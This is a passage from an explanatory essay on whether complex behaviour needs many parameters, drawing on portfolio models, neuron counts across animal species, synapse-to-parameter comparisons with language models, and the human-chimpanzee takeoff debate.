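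DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) found this effect in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*. The textbook method for choosing a portfolio needs estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how every pair of assets moves together, which makes 1,325 estimates for 50 assets. The equal-weight rule puts the same amount into each asset and needs no estimates. DeMiguel et al. compared 14 models with this rule on seven datasets, and none consistently achieved a better return relative to risk on new data. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the textbook method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal weights for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

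In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) challenged the preference for small models. They turned 15 measures, such as interest rates and dividend yields, into as many as 12,000 random combinations and fitted a weight for each. Each fit used only 12 months of returns, with a penalty that kept the weights small. On nearly a century of US data, a trading strategy based on the forecasts did better as the number of weights increased, even when there were far more weights than months in each fit.

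Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, disputes the explanation. When a model has far more weights than months of training data, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in that data. The months whose economic measures most resemble today's have the most influence, and over such a short period these are nearly always the most recent ones. The model therefore follows recent trends, and reduces its bets when conditions are volatile, whether or not the data support this. When Nagel applied it to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, it still followed the trend and performed badly.

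Kelly and Malamud defended their approach later that year in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity*. Nagel's algebra is still hard to dispute, because 12 observations can't determine more than 12 independent numbers, however many weights the model has. The other 11,988 reflect assumptions the researchers built in through the random combinations and the penalty. Those assumptions may happen to suit the stock market, but then the strategy's success would be weak evidence that a large model had learned something complex from a year of data.

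## What parameter counts across species show

In markets and simulated robots, it is hard to separate what a task requires from how researchers trained the model. Animals seem to offer cleaner evidence. A roundworm has 302 nerve cells and mostly crawls, feeds and mates, while a person has tens of billions and can learn to play chess or build a house. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection should favour a much smaller brain if it could produce the same behaviour, and there has been plenty of time for one to evolve. Many people conclude that complex behaviour needs many nerve cells and synapses and so, by analogy, many parameters.

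A separate argument concerns only humans and other apes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have writing, medicine and spacecraft. On this view, a modest increase in size took our ancestors past a threshold.

Either argument could be right without the other. If ability rose steadily with the number of neurons, rich behaviour would need large brains, but there would be no threshold between apes and people. And if there is a threshold, something other than the number of neurons might cause it.

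### How researchers count neurons

Older counts mostly used stereology, in which researchers count cells at sampled points in thin slices of brain and use those counts to estimate the total for the whole volume. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the *isotropic fractionator*, which turns the brain into a uniform soup.

For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues cut the tissue into blocks and ground each one in detergent, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. They dyed the nuclei, shook the liquid until they were evenly spread, counted those in four tiny samples and scaled up to estimate the total. An antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons then showed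 what share of the cells were neurons. If a block yields 100 millilitres of liquid with a million nuclei per millilitre, and the antibody marks 20% of them, the block had 20 million neurons.

The table gives the number of neurons in the brain or whole nervous system, and the number in the cerebral cortex (the outer part of the mammalian brain) or the pallium (the corresponding region in birds). Both regions are heavily involved in learning and planning. A ~ marks an estimate.

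| Animal | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | None | ~7,500 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | None | ~50 million |
| Honeybee | ~960,000 | None | ~1 billion |
| Mouse | ~71 million | ~14 million | ~100 billion to 1 trillion |
| Raven, a large crow | ~2.2 billion | ~1.2 billion | Unknown |
| Rhesus macaque | ~6.4 billion | ~1.7 billion | Unknown |
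| Chimpanzee | ~28 billion | ~6 to 7 billion | Unknown |
| Human | ~86 billion | ~16 billion | ~150 trillion |
| African elephant | ~257 billion | ~5.6 billion | Unknown |
| Pilot whale | ~128 billion | ~3 to 37 billion, disputed | Unknown |

Only the roundworm and fruit fly totals come from mapping every cell. The fruit fly total comes from a map of one female's brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024. The human synapse count covers only the cortex.

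The well-known figure of 86 billion human neurons is an average over just four brains, all from men, as Alain Goriely points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a 2025 essay in *Brain*. Their standard deviation was 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of roughly 73 to 99 billion. The figure is therefore imprecise, but any value in that range is still about three times the estimate for a chimpanzee.

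### The scaled-up primate brain

Before these counts, many researchers looked for something special in the proportions of the human brain. Herculano-Houzel's main finding was that it has about as many cells as expected for a primate brain of its size. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it also has the usual primate ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans.

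Primates also get more neurons from a given increase in brain size than other mammals do. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use two formulas for the number of cortical neurons in a brain of $M$ grams:

$$N_{\text{primate}} = e^{17.125}M^{0.933}, \qquad N_{\text{hoofed}} = e^{17.052}M^{0.600}.$$

The second formula is for even-toed hoofed mammals, such as giraffes, and their relatives the whales. Doubling the size of the brain multiplies cortical neurons by 1.9 in primates but by only 1.5 in this group, where neurons get larger and more spread out as brains grow. A human-sized brain of 1,460 grams would have 24.5 billion cortical neurons by the primate formula and 2 billion by the other.

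Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons, a third fewer than the primate formula predicts. That is within the normal scatter, but it doesn't support the idea that we have unusually many neurons for our brain size. Cell counts also don't measure wiring, and two brains with the same number of neurons could connect them very differently.

### Self-control in 36 species

If neuron count or brain size matters, animals with more neurons or larger brains should do better on the same test. The largest direct comparison, *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014), tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks.

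In one task, animals learned to take food from an opaque tube through the opening at its side. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the side instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the plastic. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food under one container, then watched a person move the food to another. It had to resist searching the first container.

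Species with larger brains did better overall, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to the body. This is real evidence for a link, because the tests were the same everywhere and the researchers accounted for how closely the species were related. But resisting a single wrong reach is a narrow skill and a poor measure of how rich an animal's behaviour is.

Some animals also found the tests harder for reasons other than self-control. Asian elephants, which had the largest brains in the study, did badly on the container task. Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016), in *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, suspected that many non-primates have trouble following a person's hands. They trained New Caledonian crows to track food as a person moved it, and these birds then passed more often than birds that had practised an unrelated task. A low score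 may therefore reflect a lack of practice at watching people.

Results from the crow family also weaken the link between brain size and performance on the transparent tube task. Kabadayi and colleagues reported in 2016 that ravens chose correctly in 100% of trials, jackdaws in 97% and New Caledonian crows in 92%, about as well as great apes. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, compared with around 400 for a chimpanzee's.

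Neuron counts partly explain how ravens match chimpanzees on this test with much smaller brains. Birds pack neurons tightly, so a raven has about two-thirds as many in its pallium as a rhesus macaque has in its cortex. But a chimpanzee has five times as many as a raven and does no better, probably because both already get the highest possible score. Extra neurons couldn't improve on that, just as extra parameters couldn't improve on the Gittins index. The test therefore shows that about a billion pallial neurons are enough for this task, but not what the chimpanzee's other five billion do.

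### Elephants and whales

An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. The paper concludes that the number of cortical neurons, rather than brain size or total neurons, accounts for human abilities.

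That conclusion came partly after the fact. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum best tracks cognitive ability. The elephant has 256 billion by that measure and a person about 85 billion, which would make elephants cleverer than people. Leaving out the cerebellum avoids that result. She and her colleagues justify the exclusion by pointing out that most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, while the elephant has 45. They suggest that the extra ones control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls.

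Another, independent reason to give cerebellar neurons less weight is that most are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, while a cortical neuron has thousands. If synapses are the counterpart of parameters, counting neurons greatly exaggerates the cerebellum's share. Nobody has counted an elephant's synapses, so we can't check whether counting synapses instead would put humans first.

Whales are a harder case, because researchers disagree by a factor of ten about how many cortical neurons they have. A stereological study of the long-finned pilot whale reported 37.2 billion, over twice the human number. Another reported 12.8 billion for the minke whale. Using the isotropic fractionator, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found only 3.2 billion in a minke whale, close to the 2.9 billion predicted by the formula for hoofed mammals. The same formula predicts 3 billion for a short-finned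 pilot whale.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher figures to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But the sampling error on 215 neurons is about 7%, and it is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. Even if the sampled spots were unusually dense, a whole cortex at the highest density they measured anywhere would contain only 5.1 billion neurons. Sparse sampling therefore doesn't seem enough to explain 12.8 billion.

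The lower figure may also be unreliable, because the antibody could have missed some neurons, which would then count as other cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their total for other cells roughly matches the earlier study's, but moving 9.6 billion neurons into that category would increase it by only about 8%, too small a change to show up in that comparison. The two methods have agreed in direct comparisons on other brains, and the lower figure fits the results for the whale's relatives on land, which supports it, although it comes from only one whale.

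The minke is also a filter feeder, while the highest figures are for toothed whales, such as pilot whales and orcas. Some lists of neuron counts include a figure of 11.9 billion for a short-finned pilot whale, four times the prediction, obtained with the isotropic fractionator. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026) notes that Herculano-Houzel's predictions would be wrong if this method confirmed the high counts for toothed whales. It reports that her group now has a better specimen, from a beluga.

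Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues infer that large whales are between monkeys and great apes in intelligence. They assume a link between neurons and intelligence, so their inference can't be evidence for it. They also acknowledge that a whale neuron may do less than a primate's. The minke's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer connection points than a giraffe's, and may use much of their energy to produce heat.

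### What small brains can do

In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue that researchers overrate the importance of brain size. A honeybee has under a million neurons, yet it navigates over kilometres, tells its nestmates where to find food and learns which flowers are worth visiting. It can also learn to choose whichever item matches one it has just seen, and then apply that rule to smells. Chittka and Niven cite counts of 59 distinct behaviours for honeybees, 22 for moose and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. Such counts depend on how finely observers divide up behaviour, but they provide no evidence that a moose's far larger brain gives it a wider range of behaviour than a honeybee.

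They argue that much of a large brain consists of repeated copies of the same circuits. The extra copies give sharper vision, finer control and more memory, but rarely a new kind of ability. Large animals also need larger neurons, because signals have further to travel.

In 2019 Vasas and Chittka showed that a simulated network of four neurons can estimate how many items a pattern contains, an apparently advanced skill. The simulated bee flies past the items one at a time, so the network only has to register each change in brightness and keep a running total. This takes longer than processing the whole pattern at once but needs a much smaller circuit.

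*Portia*, a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders, seems to make the same trade. In experiments by Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), spiders looked from a perch at two routes, only one of which led to the prey. They usually chose the right one, even if this meant walking away from the prey and losing sight of it. *Portia*'s brain is about the size of a pinhead. In *May 2021 News* (2021), Gwern suggests that it can manage with so few neurons because it can take hours over a hunt. A larger animal has to react within a fraction of a second, which might force it to do more work in parallel. *Portia*'s approach resembles the way a shallow language model can solve a longer problem by writing out its steps.

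Some examples of tiny circuits include only a small share of the neurons that the behaviour requires. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern mentions that a dragonfly homes in on its prey with barely 16 neurons. These neurons carry steering signals from the brain to the wing muscles. The dragonfly also needs its eyes and a large part of its brain to pick out the prey.

Insects are strong evidence that none of these feats alone needs billions of neurons, but weaker evidence against the whole argument, which is about how much an animal can do in total. If each skill takes a thousand neurons, an animal with a hundred thousand skills still needs a hundred million. People learn tens of thousands of words and recognise thousands of faces and places, and nobody has shown that a bee-sized brain could store all that. The insect examples do show that one can't tell how many neurons a task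 needs from how clever the behaviour looks.

### Bodies, relatives and individuals

Large animals have large brains partly because they have large bodies. The traditional correction is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* explains the reasoning, which is that the smaller the share of the brain needed to run the body, the more is free for thinking. Humans have the highest quotient, about 7. But capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas despite weaker cognitive abilities, and the African elephant's quotient is 1.3, about the same as a squirrel's.

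The minke whale is also some evidence against the idea that large bodies need many more neurons to run them. Outside the cortex and cerebellum, it has only 88 million neurons, about the same number as its much smaller relatives. That part of the brain includes circuits that carry movement commands and sensory signals, although the whale may need fewer of them because it lacks limbs.

Shared ancestry makes the evidence weaker than the number of species suggests. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on cognitive tests, but they inherited much of this from a common ancestor. Counting them as four independent cases would be like counting four sizes of the same language model as four designs. Crows and parrots are more informative, because their ancestors split from ours over 300 million years ago and they evolved large numbers of pallial neurons independently.

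Carnivores can help separate the effects of brain size and neuron number, because a larger brain doesn't always have more neurons. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* reports that a brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons, some 250 million, while a golden retriever's has 623 million. In a study of 39 carnivore species by Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016), bears were the best at opening a metal puzzle box for food, with nearly 70% succeeding. If only neuron number mattered, they should have done no better than cats. Strong paws may have helped them, though. The neuron count also comes from a single bear, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that it might have lost some neurons because of hibernation.

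The pattern across species doesn't extend to individuals. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, found that mice with more neurons also had smaller cells, so brain size was a poor guide to neuron number.

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks why people's abilities seem to differ greatly when human brain size varies by less than a factor of two. If brains followed the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, a brain 1.5 times as large would have a loss only 3% lower. Millidge considers several explanations, including that small differences in loss might separate people who can do many tasks from those who can't, and that harmful mutations might make some brains noisier. He also suspects that we exaggerate differences in ability, because intelligence tests leave out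 everything that nearly everyone can do.

One reply to his post compares individual brains to training runs in which every setting varies slightly. On this view, size explains little about any one brain, though it can still matter for the average of a species. This is plausible. Similarly, networks that differ only in their random seeds can get very different scores.

Millidge also claims that intelligence rises as a power law with brain size across species, which goes beyond the evidence. He cites Herculano-Houzel's work when a reader challenges a related claim, but her power laws relate brain mass to the number of cells. Nobody has a unit in which a macaque is, say, three times as intelligent as a mouse. Without one, the data can at best rank species by intelligence, and a power law's exponent can't be estimated from a ranking.

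### A mouse and a language model

Estimates of an animal brain's parameter count usually treat each synapse as one parameter. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. A mouse has between 100 billion and a trillion synapses. By this measure, the model is at least as large as a mouse's brain and at most 1% as large as a human's.

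Kimi K2 writes programs and answers university-level questions, but a language model can't find food, avoid cats and raise young in places it has never seen, as a mouse does. Parameter counts therefore don't rank the two on a single scale of ability. The comparison also shows that a system can write a working program without having as many parameters as a human brain has synapses.

The exchange rate could be wrong in either direction:

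- Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated from synapse sizes in a rat's hippocampus that a synapse can store about 4.7 bits, not far from the few bits per parameter that researchers have measured in language models.
- Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron closely, so a neuron does more than add up its inputs. This would make a synapse worth more than a parameter.
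- A language model applies the same parameters to every token it reads, while a brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge in each part of the visual field. This would make a parameter worth more than a synapse.
- Genes fix much of the wiring in some animals, especially in worms and insects, so not every synapse is something the animal has learned.

GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth many parameters, as some neuroscientists think, the ratio might be 1 to 100,000 or more. Gwern argues that either the brain contains an enormous amount that GPT-3 lacks, or it uses far more synapses than it needs, because GPT-3 doesn't seem to him to know less than a hundred-thousandth of what a person does. He also notes that children who lose half their brain to surgery can develop surprisingly well.

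Gwern suggests that the extra synapses help us learn from little data. Someone who read without a break for 80 years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 10 billion words. Llama 3's training text was over a thousand times as long. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so having more synapses than its knowledge requires might help an animal that has only one short life to learn in. Gwern calls the idea speculative and proposes testing it by training a model with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a small amount of text. If he is right, the size of the human brain reflects our limited experience as much as the complexity of our behaviour.

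Within a group of related species, animals with more cortical neurons tend to behave more flexibly. But we can hardly use this pattern to estimate how many parameters a language model needs for a task, because that number differs even between families of language models.

### Three times the brain, and spacecraft

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees to argue that capability can rise steeply. He points out that the two lines separated only a few million years ago, which left little time to evolve complicated new machinery. The most visible change was in brain size. Our ancestors' brains kept growing despite the drawbacks of larger brains, so the benefits of each increase must have outweighed them. He concludes that the returns on larger brains were not falling steeply, and that a fairly small improvement in an AI system might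 likewise have very large effects.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepts the facts but disputes the inference. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution hardly selected them for it. It selected them for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, where the human advantage is much smaller. A few simple changes might make an animal far better at science if evolution never optimised it for science. Developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so they should already have made such simple improvements at each size. Christiano therefore expects AI to pass through intermediate levels of usefulness instead of going directly from chimpanzee level to human level.

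Yudkowsky has often pointed out that evolution didn't select humans for science either. Our ancestors made hand axes and outwitted each other, and people with the same kind of brain later went to the Moon. This is a good reply to the idea that each skill needs its own selection. But it doesn't refute Christiano's main point, because making tools and learning from others are much closer to technology than anything chimpanzees depend on. The central disagreement is whether a chimpanzee-sized brain could have supported technology if evolution had selected for it.

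Living apes can't show whether abilities rise abruptly or gradually with brain size, because there is a gap between their brain sizes and ours. The gap in size between the two largest versions of GPT-3 leaves the same question open. Fossil species fill part of the gap between living apes and humans. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly two-thirds the size of ours and made well-shaped hand axes, which chimpanzees don't, but the design of those axes changed little for over a million years. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, had a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. Some toolmaking therefore seems possible with an ape-sized brain, and intermediate brains seem to have had intermediate results, which fits a gradual rise better than an abrupt one. However, stone tools are a very incomplete record of what these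 species could do.

### Toddlers, apes and culture

A third explanation is that the decisive difference is how well people learn from each other. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half.

| Group | Tasks about space, quantity and cause | Tasks about learning from and understanding others |
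|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children already had brains more than twice the size of the chimpanzees', but they did no better on physical problems. They did do better on social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following someone's gaze. If a larger brain simply raised general ability, the children should have done better on both.

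The comparison has two weaknesses. Humans tested both the children and the apes, and the children had grown up among people who point at things and show them how objects work, which probably widened the gap in social scores. Many of the apes were also fully grown, while the children were far from their adult ability, so the equal physical scores don't show that adult humans and adult apes would score equally. Still, social learning seems to develop early and strongly in humans, before any large advantage in physical reasoning appears.

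Even a small improvement in learning from others can have a large effect over many generations. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction $r$ of what it knows and adds $a$ new discoveries. Knowledge then grows until the losses equal the additions, at

$$K = \frac{a}{1-r}.$$

If 90% of a society's knowledge survives each generation, the total levels off at 10 times what one generation discovers. If better copying raises that share to 99%, the total levels off at 100 times. If knowledge also helps people make new discoveries, the total may not level off at all. A gradual change in individuals can therefore produce an abrupt change in what a society achieves, without any abrupt change in the brain.

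History supports the role of culture. Human brains have been about their present size for roughly 300,000 years, but farming is about 12,000 years old and spacecraft less than a century old, so growth in brain size can't explain either. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that after rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its small population gradually lost skills such as making bone tools, because there were too few people to preserve and improve them. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have given up tools they no longer needed.

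Brain size matters as well as culture, and tripling the brain may have been necessary without being enough. Copying well, speaking a language and remembering what others teach may all need a large cortex, and the smaller-brained *Homo erectus* had long enough to accumulate technology but apparently didn't. However, most of the contrast between spacecraft and termite-fishing sticks comes from thousands of generations of stored knowledge, so one person's brain differs from a chimpanzee's much less than that contrast suggests.

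A language model gets accumulated human knowledge directly from its training text. It doesn't have to pass whatever threshold our ancestors passed when they began to build on each other's discoveries, so we can't estimate how many parameters a model needs to use that knowledge from the size of their brains at that point.
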